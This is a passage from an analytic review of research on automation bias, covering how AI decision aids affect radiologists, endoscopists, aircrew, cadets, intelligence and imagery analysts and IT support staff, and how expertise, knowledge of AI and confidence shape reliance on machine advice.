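Real misses by a commercial tool reduced readers' performance more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten readers examine mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with the tool. On 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71 to 39 percent. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases, which is consistent with people looking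 less carefully when the software finds nothing.

With the AI, the readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly marked, 61 percent compared with 79 percent without it. So they had become less willing to recall anyone, like the readers who used the aid in the 2004 mammogram experiment. The suspicion scores that the tool printed beside each mark may explain part of this. On one normal mammogram with marks scored at 35, 35 and 10 percent, only two of the ten readers raised a false alarm, down from six without AI. A low score can evidently reassure readers even though the box beside it marks the area as suspicious. The experiment did not compare readers by experience, so it doesn't show whether specialists resist this reassurance better than trainees do.

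Wrong advice can also change people's decisions even when they classify an image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with risk estimates from a language model. When the estimates were wrong, trainees who had put the image in the correct category still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4 percent of cases. The opposite pattern, a wrong category with the right management, appeared in 4.3 percent. An experiment that records only how people classify an image could miss this effect. An analyst might likewise recognise a fuel truck but still report a possible launcher because the software rated it highly and ignoring the rating felt risky. All the participants were trainees, so it is unknown whether senior staff would do the same.

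In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) tried to test whether the best form of advice depends on expertise. They gave 11 physicians and 10 medical students X-rays of children's broken forearms. One version of the software recommended a diagnosis and defended it, and the other gave feedback on the user's own ideas. Every third case contained a wrong recommendation. The researchers concluded that students handled the cases with wrong recommendations worse when using the feedback version, and that physicians did not. But none of their hypotheses reached significance (p = 0.21 for this one), and they acknowledged that the sample was too small. The paper is also inconsistent about which version a positive difference favours, so even the direction of the result is uncertain. At most, the study suggests that giving people more control over their conclusions may not help those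 who lack the knowledge to test them.

### Whether unaided skill survives the aid

The protection from experience presumably depends on people keeping their skill. Someone with 20 years in the job may become less able to notice what the software missed if they stop practising the search because the software does it.

The main evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid at the end of 2021. The aid marks possible growths on the live video, so the task is much like watching drone footage with automated boxes. The centres then switched the aid on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the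 aid in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before they began using the aid, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

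One of the researchers, Marcin Romańczyk, told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him, and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. Doctors who had got used to the AI's marks may have searched less actively, even when they knew no marks would appear. This is more plausible than a loss of skill, because three months seems a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma.

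But the study cannot show that the aid caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce the aid. Anything else that changed that winter could be responsible, including workload. The analysis covers 795 examinations before the aid was introduced and 1,382 afterwards (648 without the aid and 734 with it), even though it leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. The same doctors may have been considerably busier, and doctors find less when they are tired or hurried.

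The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. These differences don't seem to explain the result. Before adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 27 percent lower after the aid arrived (an odds ratio of 0.73), and adjusting for age and sex lowered the ratio further, to 0.69. Other differences could remain, since the records of more than a third of patients don't include the reason for the examination.

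It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate before and after, about 6 per 100 examinations. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. There were too few cases to rule out a serious loss, but the doctors seem to have mainly missed less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian follow-up found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI aid. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

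| | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but had no measurable effect on the experienced ones. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, although the researchers had expected the benefit to persist. The inexperienced group's apparent lasting improvement, to 36.3 percent, nearly vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination (odds ratio 1.03). Three of the seven doctors had also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

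For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the Polish interval reaches 0.89, so a moderate loss would fit both studies. The Norwegian study also used a different measure, which left out growths under 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected a similar loss if the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas. It also had no comparison group, so general improvement over its three and a half years could have hidden some loss.

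The Norwegian figures also show that experience can be a poor guide to how often a doctor finds growths. The researchers counted anyone with more than 1,000 colonoscopies as experienced, and before the aid, these six doctors found growths in 12 to 37 percent of their examinations. Differences among their patients must explain some of that spread, but it is far larger than any change linked to the aid. As a group, the experienced doctors found growths slightly less often than the inexperienced ones.

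Whether AI assistance causes deskilling remains an open question. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal. The evidence against deskilling is therefore at least as good as the evidence for it, though all of it covers months or a few years. For imagery analysts, the risk probably depends on how much they still search for themselves. Pierson describes analysts who mostly scan by hand, which suggests that few have yet had the chance to lose the habit. Agencies could therefore still record analysts' unaided detection rates before software takes over more of the search.

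## Pilots and intelligence professionals who discount machine advice

Experts who resist wrong advice may resist good advice as well. The Haifa radar analysts rejected most false cues, but they also rejected enough correct ones to cancel out the benefit. In combat, rejecting correct advice can do far more harm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

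People can give a machine's advice little weight for different reasons. Someone who prefers human advice will give a machine less weight than an equally accurate colleague, while someone who is very confident in their own judgement will discount both. Someone with good grounds for thinking the advice is poor isn't discounting it, because poor advice deserves little weight. The reason matters because redesigning the software won't help much with an analyst who ignores everybody, and persuading analysts to trust a bad detector would do harm.

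Researchers have looked for discounting in aircrew, officer cadets and intelligence professionals, though only one of the experiments below tested imagery analysts.

### A human controller or a drone

In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) had French military aircrew choose between a human and a machine. Participants flew an imaginary close air support mission, an air attack on enemy ground targets near friendly troops. A human controller on the ground and an autonomous AI drone each supplied an aerial image of the supposed target. The images showed different places that both matched the target's description, and participants had five seconds to click on one. A label rated each source 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent reliable. Each participant made 64 choices, four for each combination of labels.

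One group had 37 student pilots with an average age of 24. The other had 37 pilots and navigators from operational fighter squadrons, with an average age of 38, who had flown real missions of this kind. The older group favoured the human over the AI. Marchand and colleagues had expected the opposite, because some earlier studies had found older people more prone to automation bias.

| Share of choices for the human's image | Students | Experienced aircrew | p-value for the difference |
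|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelled more reliable | 76% | 89% | 0.03 |
| Equal reliability | 60% | 71% | 0.08 |
| AI labelled more reliable | 37% | 28% | 0.25 |

When the human and the machine were labeled equally reliable, the experienced aircrew clearly preferred the human, whether both were labeled 20 percent or 90 percent reliable. The students leaned the same way, but their preference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The paper's abstract describes the preference as stronger among the experts, but chance could explain the difference between the groups.

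The students may have preferred humans as much as the experienced aircrew did, but given less attention to the labels and more to the pictures. Their choices were closer to 50 percent in every row of the table. If they had behaved exactly like the experienced aircrew on six trials in ten and picked an image at random on the other four, they would have chosen the human's image 73, 63 and 37 percent of the time, which is very close to what they did. Less attention to the labels would also explain why the students followed the more reliable source less closely. They chose it 76 percent of the time when it was the human and 63 percent when it was the AI, compared with 89 and 72 percent for the experienced aircrew.

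Choosing the human over an equally reliable AI also sacrificed no reliability, since participants had to break the tie somehow. Participants seemed to discount the AI when they chose the human's image even though the AI had the higher reliability label. Experienced aircrew made slightly fewer of these choices than students.

There is still good evidence that both groups together preferred the human, because they followed the more reliable source less often when it was the AI (p = 0.002). People were more willing to follow the AI when its label was much higher than the controller's than when it was only slightly higher. When the controller had the higher label, they followed the controller as readily with a small advantage as with a large one.

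This experiment isolates a preference for humans fairly well, because participants never gave an answer of their own that they might have wanted to defend. It can't show whether the preference was a mistake, because neither image was objectively right and participants couldn't find out whether the labels were true. Aircrew who know what real controllers do might reasonably doubt that a percentage captures everything a person on the ground can contribute. Age and experience also varied together, since all the students were 28 or younger and all the experienced participants were 29 or older.

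Kahn and colleagues found no such preference among future American officers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

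The cadets changed their answers on 14 percent of trials with advice, and the public on 23 percent. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to the cadets. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told testing was still under way, but this information made no such difference to the public.

The French aircrew may have favoured the human partly because they saw both sources side by side. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood 2023), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, describes stock-forecasting experiments that fit this explanation. People who received advice from both a human expert and an algorithm gave the human more weight, but people who received advice from only one gave it the same weight whichever source it came from. An analyst looking at boxes drawn by software usually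 has no colleague's boxes to compare them with, so the West Point arrangement is probably closer to the analyst's situation.

### Confidence in one's own answer

The clearest evidence of professionals discounting advice from any source comes from forecasting. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees or contractors, and 301 lay people recruited online. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave the probability of three events:

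- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016
- a North American country, the EU or an EU member imposing sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year
- the United Kingdom formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017

Each person answered, saw a piece of advice and answered again. The advice was the same number for everyone, but the researchers attributed it to an algorithm for some participants and to other people for the rest. They then calculated how far each person had moved towards it:

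weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 40 percent, sees advice of 20 percent and settles on 35 percent has given the advice a weight of 25 percent. When the adviser is a randomly chosen person, averaging the two answers, a weight of 50 percent, is usually most accurate. In earlier research, people typically gave advice a weight of about 30 to 35 percent.

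The lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it less than 30 percent weight whatever its source, so they weren't averse to algorithms in particular. A researcher who tested only algorithmic advice could easily have concluded that they were. Logg and colleagues mention a similar result from law, where experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice about likely verdicts than law students did.

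Another experiment in the same paper shows how confidence in oneself can look like distrust of a machine. Logg and colleagues let 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus in a task about air travel. In one group, 88 percent chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while in the other, only 66 percent chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, so the difference seems to come from people's attachment to their own answers. Most people in the second group still chose the algorithm, but they had not yet seen it make a mistake.

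Security professionals may be especially prone to overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". But the two studies tested different people, so we can only infer that overconfidence led participants in Logg's experiment to give machine advice little weight.

The professionals were also older than the lay people (46 on average, compared with 39), and a larger share were men (67 of the 70). The study defined expertise by occupation rather than measured skill, and the professionals rated how often they made forecasts at work at only 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the lay people.

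Hood instead used an experiment to make some people believe they had expertise. The participants in this part of the work were 260 online workers, not intelligence professionals, and they played film executives deciding which films to make. Some received tips that helped them on a short test, and others received irrelevant tips. Afterwards the first group rated their own expertise at about 5.1 out of 7 and the second at 1.6, although neither group knew much about film production. An AI agent then recommended whether to produce each film.

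For some participants, the agent switched from words to percentages, or the reverse, after the practice round. Participants who thought themselves non-experts then accepted more of its recommendations, while those who thought themselves experts were largely unaffected. Hood had expected the experts to be steadier but had not expected an unfamiliar format to make the non-experts more compliant. Hood tested whether the non-experts' lack of confidence explained the effect and found that it did not.

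The result suggests that believing oneself an expert makes the format of advice matter less. It doesn't show that this belief makes people reject good advice, because there were no right answers, and Hood instead paid participants for agreeing with the majority of earlier respondents.

### Whether the advice deserved more weight

Logg and colleagues concluded that discounting advice had made the professionals less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when they thought the advice came from people, but the lay people were more accurate when they thought it came from an algorithm.

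The advice itself was a mixed bag, though.

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Cyber sanctions | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| UK starting to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The average is 0.68, so someone who adopted all three pieces of advice would have done worse than someone who answered 50 percent every time. On the cyber question, anyone who started above 12 percent did better by ignoring the advice. The advice may still have been sensible when people saw it, since the sanctions came only two days before the deadline. But three events are far too few to show how much weight people should have given the forecasts.

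The photograph provides better evidence that discounting advice could reduce accuracy. The advice was 163 pounds and the person weighed 164, so anyone whose first guess was well off lost accuracy by not moving toward the advice. However, the researchers compared accuracy only on the three forecasts. The evidence that the professionals moved less is therefore much stronger than the evidence that moving less made them less accurate.

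The West Point experiment has a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues recorded algorithm aversion, which they defined as failing to follow correct AI advice, in 44.4 percent of the cadets' easier trials with AI advice and 45.1 percent of the public's. These similar rates are weak evidence that the cadets rejected as much good advice as the public, because the count probably includes trials on which someone's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. Only about half the AI's recommendations were correct, so the percentages would otherwise mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten of the correct ones, which is hard to believe of cadets who had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly without help. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

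The results for wrong advice are easier to interpret. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for background, the cadets followed 8 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations and the public 18 percent. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. The public had scored 52 percent during practice, barely better than guessing, so the cadets probably started with more correct answers, yet they gave up fewer.

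The cadets' skill therefore justified some of their confidence. Their response to the descriptions of testing also looks like sensible distrust, since they had no other evidence of the adviser's quality. But the descriptions were uninformative, because recommendations were as likely to be wrong as right however much testing the adviser had supposedly undergone. The best policy was to ignore every recommendation.

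The comparison doesn't show that military training produced these habits. Members of the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets also knew more about AI, and 72 percent of them were men, compared with 43 percent of the public group. None of the cadets was an experienced officer yet, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of long service.

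### Imagery analysts counting cars

Hood's monograph includes the only one of these experiments that tested imagery analysts. Hood, who worked at the NGA, talked with intelligence staff and reports that some enjoy working with AI systems while others avoid them whenever they can. To study this, Hood recruited 75 analysts with a background in geospatial intelligence, of whom 47 finished. They averaged about eight years of imagery experience. Hood asked them to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images while the screen showed an AI agent's count.

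Some analysts saw a single number, while others saw the counts from six statistical models and how well each fitted the data, so they could work out which model to prefer. Hood called the second format more explainable.

Analysts with the fuller display made smaller errors than those who saw the single number, averaging 3.9 compared with 6.1 (p = 0.03). But their answers were no closer to the agent's (p = 0.26), so following it more does not explain their greater accuracy. Analysts who saw the single number tended to think they had relied on the agent more, although they hadn't, so self-reports may be a poor substitute for measuring reliance.

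The fuller display may have helped by giving analysts a reason to distrust the agent. In Hood's example screen, the six models' counts for one image ranged from 4 to 26. An analyst who sees that much disagreement has good reason to count the cars again. Hood did not test this explanation, but it would explain better answers without greater reliance.

Analysts would also have been right to distrust the agent. Its counts were random numbers centred on the correct answer, and in Hood's simulation they had almost no correlation with it, so a single count was almost useless to an analyst. The experiment can't show that these analysts discounted useful advice, because they received none. It also included nobody working without the agent and no novices, so it can't show whether the agent helped or whether experience changed how people used it.

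In a second experiment, Hood had 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the NGA count errors in written passages. Half could choose between the simple and fuller displays, and 68 percent of them picked the simple one. Those who chose their display did as well with either version as people assigned the fuller one. Again, they did not follow the agent more closely. Hood suggests that having a choice made them work harder.

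Eighty-nine percent of those with a choice finished the experiment, compared with 45 percent of those without one. Hood treats this as a sign of engagement, which is plausible, but the difference also makes the accuracy results harder to trust, because the people without a choice who stayed may have been unusually diligent. The monograph also gives the same pair of averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for the number of errors and for people's ratings of their own reliance, so at least one pair is probably a copying mistake.

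The findings on dislike are also unclear. Hood's results for the car-counting task link the fuller display to less dislike of the agent, but the monograph's conclusion links it to more. The link was weaker in the second experiment. Neither the display nor the choice measurably changed how closely the analysts followed the agent.

A researcher could test why imagery analysts reject detections by showing them the same useful marks and telling some analysts that software made them and others that a colleague did. Analysts who prefer human advice would accept more marks when told a colleague made them, while those who trust mainly themselves would reject too many from either source. The researcher could also vary the marks' accuracy and let the analysts see the results, to measure how much of their distrust was justified.

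## Knowledge of AI and intermediate experience as predictors of reliance

Most of the experiments described so far compare two or three groups, such as students and professionals. Comparing only two groups would miss a pattern in which people with intermediate experience rely on software most, or gain most from it. Two well-known studies report such a pattern, one for knowledge of AI and the other for years in a job.

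### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 young people whom Kahn and colleagues compared with West Point cadets came from a survey reported in Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024. The survey tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on the same aircraft task. Respondents practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more, mostly with advice from a supposed AI or human analyst.

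Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it and people who know a lot to recognise both its uses and its limits. They expected those in between to rely on it too much, because people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it (a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect).

The researchers combined scores for knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of "AI background". Two quiz questions tested knowledge. Familiarity depended on whether respondents had heard about AI, followed news about it, or studied or worked with it. Experience covered programming and the use of tools such as translation websites, including whether respondents realised that these tools used AI. Knowledge counted for only a fifth of the index because the quiz was so hard that 25 people answered both questions correctly.

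Respondents changed their answers after 23 percent of all recommendations. The table gives the researchers' estimates for an otherwise average person receiving AI advice.

| Chance of changing an answer after AI advice | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

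The rise in answer changes at low scores is better established than the fall at high scores. In the fitted model, the log-odds of changing an answer vary with the index b as 1.289b − 1.547b². This peaks at b = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) = 0.42, but about three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31, so the evidence for the fall comes from a fairly small group. The figure of 16 percent for the combined index seems to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, about the highest score in the sample, the same coefficients give 19 percent, so the people who knew most about AI changed their answers about as often as those who knew least. The unadjusted averages fall at higher scores, but they peak near 0.2, so it is unclear where "a little knowledge" ends.

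Respondents who changed their answers often were also not necessarily relying too much on the recommendations. As in the West Point experiment, the recommendations were right only half the time. Respondents couldn't know that, but even those with the least AI background changed their answers a fifth of the time because of worthless advice, so it is odd to describe them as averse to algorithms.

An appendix to the paper gives more direct evidence of good judgement. Among respondents who did badly in practice, those with the lowest levels of AI background made improvements in about half of their changes after AI advice, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the highest. This fits the idea that knowledgeable people are more selective. But knowing about AI seems unlikely to help anyone judge the shape of a wing, so respondents with more AI background may just have been paying more attention.

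The respondents were members of the public, so the curve concerns knowledge of AI and not analytic skill. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. But the average practice score was only 2.65 out of five. Guessing would give scores with a standard deviation of 1.12, and the actual figure was 1.21, so most of the differences between respondents were luck. Respondents saw their results, so a high score gained by luck could still have made them more confident, and the researchers used the practice score as their measure of self-confidence.

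The West Point cadets provide a partial check on the curve. Their AI background averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, or about 0.39 with the original weights, compared with 0.25 for the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along the curve, towards well-judged reliance. On the fitted curve, however, the cadets were close to the peak and should have changed their answers about as often as the public, but they changed them much less often. If the peak is really near 0.2, as in the unadjusted averages, the cadets were past it and the argument is stronger.

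Kahn and colleagues also put AI background and practice scores into one model of how often people followed wrong AI advice, based on 870 decisions. Neither had a detectable effect, but being a cadet still did. The model allowed only for straight-line effects, so it could have missed one that rose and then fell. The practice scores also came from just five aircraft, which again makes them a poor measure of skill.

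Attitudes to AI may affect reliance separately from knowledge of it. Horowitz and Kahn found that the description of the AI's testing made little difference to respondents with below-average trust in AI, but those with more trust changed their answers more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI, and those with more favourable attitudes corrected fewer of its mistakes.

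### Ability against aversion

Experience of the work itself is distinct from knowledge of AI. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that such experience makes people better at judging whether advice is right, though they learn less from each additional year. But they also argue that it makes people more inclined to reject advice, including good advice. In earlier studies, experts tended to trust their own judgement over any adviser's, as the national security professionals did in their forecasts.

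An invented example shows how these two forces can produce a peak. Suppose a worker handles 100 problems with a tool. The table gives the number of extra problems the worker solves by judging the tool's advice, and the number the worker loses by rejecting good advice.

| Years of experience (invented figures) | Gained through ability | Lost through aversion | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
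| 3 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 9 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 12 | 22 | 16 | 6 |

Between the third and sixth years, ability adds six problems and aversion takes away four, so the net gain grows by two. Over the next three years, ability adds only three and aversion takes away another four, so the net gain shrinks by one. The net gain peaks when the amount ability adds in one more year equals the amount aversion takes away.

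Slower learning alone doesn't make the net gain fall. If aversion reduced the gain by only one problem every three years, the net gain would go from 0 to 11, 16, 18 and 18, with no decline after 12 years. Using the theory to predict where the peak should be, or whether anyone will reach it during a career, therefore requires measuring the two forces separately.

Allen and Choudhury tested the idea at a large Indian technology company. Its support staff handle tickets, or requests for help with problems such as a forgotten password or a failed server. A new tool compared the text of each ticket with 7,000 sets of instructions, listed the most likely matches and carried out the one the worker chose. Its top recommendation was right about 90 percent of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

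The company ran the experiment with 153 volunteers, who had up to 15 years' experience. Each had four hours for eight tickets, usually four to solve by hand and four near-copies to solve with the tool. Overall, they resolved 70 percent of tickets with the tool and 68 percent without it, but the results look very different when the volunteers are split by experience.

| IT experience | Workers | Effect of the tool on tickets resolved | Same, first appearance of each ticket only |
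|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | 45 | −21 points | −29 points |
| Over 3, up to 6 years | 44 | +16 points | −1 point |
| Over 6, up to 9 years | 26 | +20 points | +21 points |
| Over 9 years | 38 | −5 points | +5 points |

The tool clearly helped the two middle groups and clearly hurt the least experienced, but the small loss for the most experienced could be due to chance. Allen and Choudhury also fitted separate straight lines to less and more experienced workers, which avoids assuming a curve, and the lines sloped in opposite directions. Horowitz and Kahn did not report such a test. The pattern also held within the middle grade of staff, which matters because each grade had its own set of tickets.

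The last column excludes tickets that the worker had already seen in the other mode. The newest workers' disadvantage is as large as before, but the drop after nine years is now small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that beginners used this tool badly is therefore stronger than the evidence that veterans did.

Most of the workers' errors were rejections of correct recommendations. Of every 100 tickets they handled with the tool, its top recommendation was right for about 90, and they rejected 14 of those. They accepted six of the ten wrong ones. The paper calls the rejections "errors of commission", which is almost the reverse of the term's usual meaning. In most of the rejections, the worker "released" the ticket, which meant choosing none of the tool's suggestions and leaving the problem for someone to solve by hand.

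New and experienced workers seem to have released tickets for different reasons. The least experienced tended to release harder tickets, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to solve than the ones these new workers attempted. In interviews, they said they hadn't known enough to judge the suggestion. The most experienced released easy and hard tickets alike. They said they couldn't run a script "blindly" when a mistake might bring down a key server and they would have to answer for it.

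Allen and Choudhury call this aversion, but some of it may have been sensible caution. The experiment counted a released ticket as a failure, just like one the worker got wrong. In ordinary work, somebody would have spent some time solving the released ticket by hand, while a bad script could have done real damage. The scoring therefore exaggerates the harm from rejecting the tool's advice, for both new and experienced workers. Imagery analysts, who are personally responsible for their judgements, may have similar reasons for caution, although a box on an image is easier to inspect than a script when only its title is shown.

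Beginners' reluctance to use the tool is surprising given the German mammogram experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists followed much of the AI's advice. The radiologists had just seen ten good suggestions in a row, whereas the support workers did not know how accurate their tool was. A beginner who cannot judge advice may accept it or avoid it, depending on what they have heard about its source and how serious a mistake would be.

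### Practice and seniority

Years in a job reflect both experience of the task and seniority. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023), in *Friend or Foe?*, separated the two in a field study of medical chart coding, where workers turn patients' records into standard codes. They measured task experience by how much of the specific task a worker had done. According to SciTechDaily, workers with little task experience used the AI less effectively, while senior workers may have been reluctant to use it because they worried about its risks.

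If so, the ability that Allen and Choudhury describe may depend on practice, and the aversion on rank. The peak at intermediate experience would then reflect how quickly people in that company gain practice and responsibility, and it could move or disappear elsewhere. A junior analyst who has searched thousands of images might have the ability without the aversion, while a manager who has returned to imagery after years away might have the aversion without the ability.

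Nobody seems to have repeated the support-desk experiment, and studies of other kinds of work disagree about who gains most. The American Marketing Association (2020) describes a trial with two financial technology companies. In one of its experiments, either an AI or a human coach trained 429 sales agents, and the AI's advantage was greatest for agents in the middle of the performance rankings. Performance rankings are a more direct measure of skill than years in the job, but a coach trains people rather than advising them on each decision.

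The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes cases in which the gains from AI did not peak at intermediate experience. In one company's customer support, the least skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour with AI, while the most skilled worked only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. In an experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'.

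Differences in how hard the advice was to check might explain some of the disagreement. A support agent can read a suggested reply and see at once whether it makes sense, so even a beginner can use it safely. The IT workers saw only the title of a script and had to imagine what it would do. If reliance peaks at intermediate experience mainly when advice is hard to check, the peak should be weaker for boxes around obvious ships than for boxes around blurred shapes under trees. No study has tested this.

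### People who say they know the task

Personnel records show years of experience, but many studies instead ask people how well they know a task, and their answers can be misleading. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, measured both claimed familiarity and actual knowledge in 529 people recruited online.

Participants played a game in which three diners repeatedly order either a hotdog or a lobster and split the bill equally. A diner always does better in a single round by ordering lobster, but all three do better if everyone orders hotdogs. The other two diners were simulated and usually copied the participant's previous order. Participants could move the mouse over an assistant called the Dining Guru to see which dish it recommended.

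Before training, participants rated their familiarity with games of this type. After training, they took an 11-question test on the rules and the best choices. People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test (a correlation of about −0.3) and played slightly worse.

People who claimed more familiarity also said they trusted the assistant more, yet they followed its advice less. A rise of one standard deviation in claimed familiarity went with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in reported trust and a fall of 0.29 in how often their choices matched the advice. Test scores had no direct link with trust or with following the advice. However, people who scored well kept better track of the game, and through that they followed the advice slightly more.

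Following the advice less was usually a mistake. The assistant came in three versions, which picked the best dish 78, 68 or 60 percent of the time, while participants picked it 59 percent of the time. On average, they would have done no worse by copying even the worst version, but their choices matched the assistant's advice in only a third of rounds. Guessing between two dishes would have matched the advice about half the time, so participants must often have ignored the assistant. The people who claimed the most familiarity consulted it less.

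Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these people thought the assistant was good but that they were better. This is plausible and fits a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people in that study who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations that they should have accepted. But there is another possible explanation for the trust result. Participants reported both familiarity and trust by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and some people agree with almost any statement. Someone clicking through quickly could claim to know the game and trust the assistant, yet fail the test and never look at the advice.

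Half the participants also saw an explanation of the advice, a bar chart of the points each dish was expected to earn. The explanation helped only the quarter who claimed the least familiarity, whose choices then matched the advice about 40 percent of the time instead of 30. In the quarter who claimed the most, it didn't clearly change how often they followed the advice, but it made them less aware of what the other diners were doing. The researchers call this automation bias, which seems too strong because these participants didn't follow wrong advice more often. They may have been less aware of the other diners because they had too much to look at.

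### Three different curves

These results measure different things, even though two of them have the same shape.

| Study | What varies between people | What the study measured | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Knowledge of AI, familiarity and experience with it | Answers changed after AI advice | Rises, then falls |
| Allen and Choudhury | Years of IT work | Tickets resolved with the tool compared with by hand | Rises, then falls |
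| Schaffer and colleagues | Claimed familiarity with the task | Choices that matched the advice | Falls |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the aircraft study as a sign of too much reliance, whereas the peak in the IT study marks the workers who gained most. The same person can also fall at different points on the two scales. For example, an imagery analyst with 15 years' service who has never read about machine learning would be at the far right of the IT curve but the far left of the aircraft curve. The studies therefore neither confirm nor contradict one another, and none of them shows that mid-career analysts will make the best use of automated detections.

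To find out how these influences combine, researchers would have to measure task skill and knowledge of AI properly in the same people. The West Point study came closest, with a short practice test and an AI quiz. More recent work often relies on self-assessment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about used cars, measured expertise with one question about participants' familiarity with assessing prices, and familiarity with AI with three more self-ratings. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) deliberately studies perceived expertise, on the grounds that people's sense of their own competence shapes how they respond to advice. Perceived expertise is reasonable to study, but it can't stand in for skill, since the people in the dining game who claimed to know the most about the task actually knew the least.

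## Training in which the automation fails

People can know a lot about AI, or about their own job, without having seen a particular aid make a mistake. Psychologists have therefore tried showing trainees an aid's mistakes early. This makes people check more, and there is weaker evidence that they follow wrong advice less often afterwards. The benefit seems limited to the kind of failure they saw in training, so someone who has learned that an aid misses faults may still believe everything it displays.

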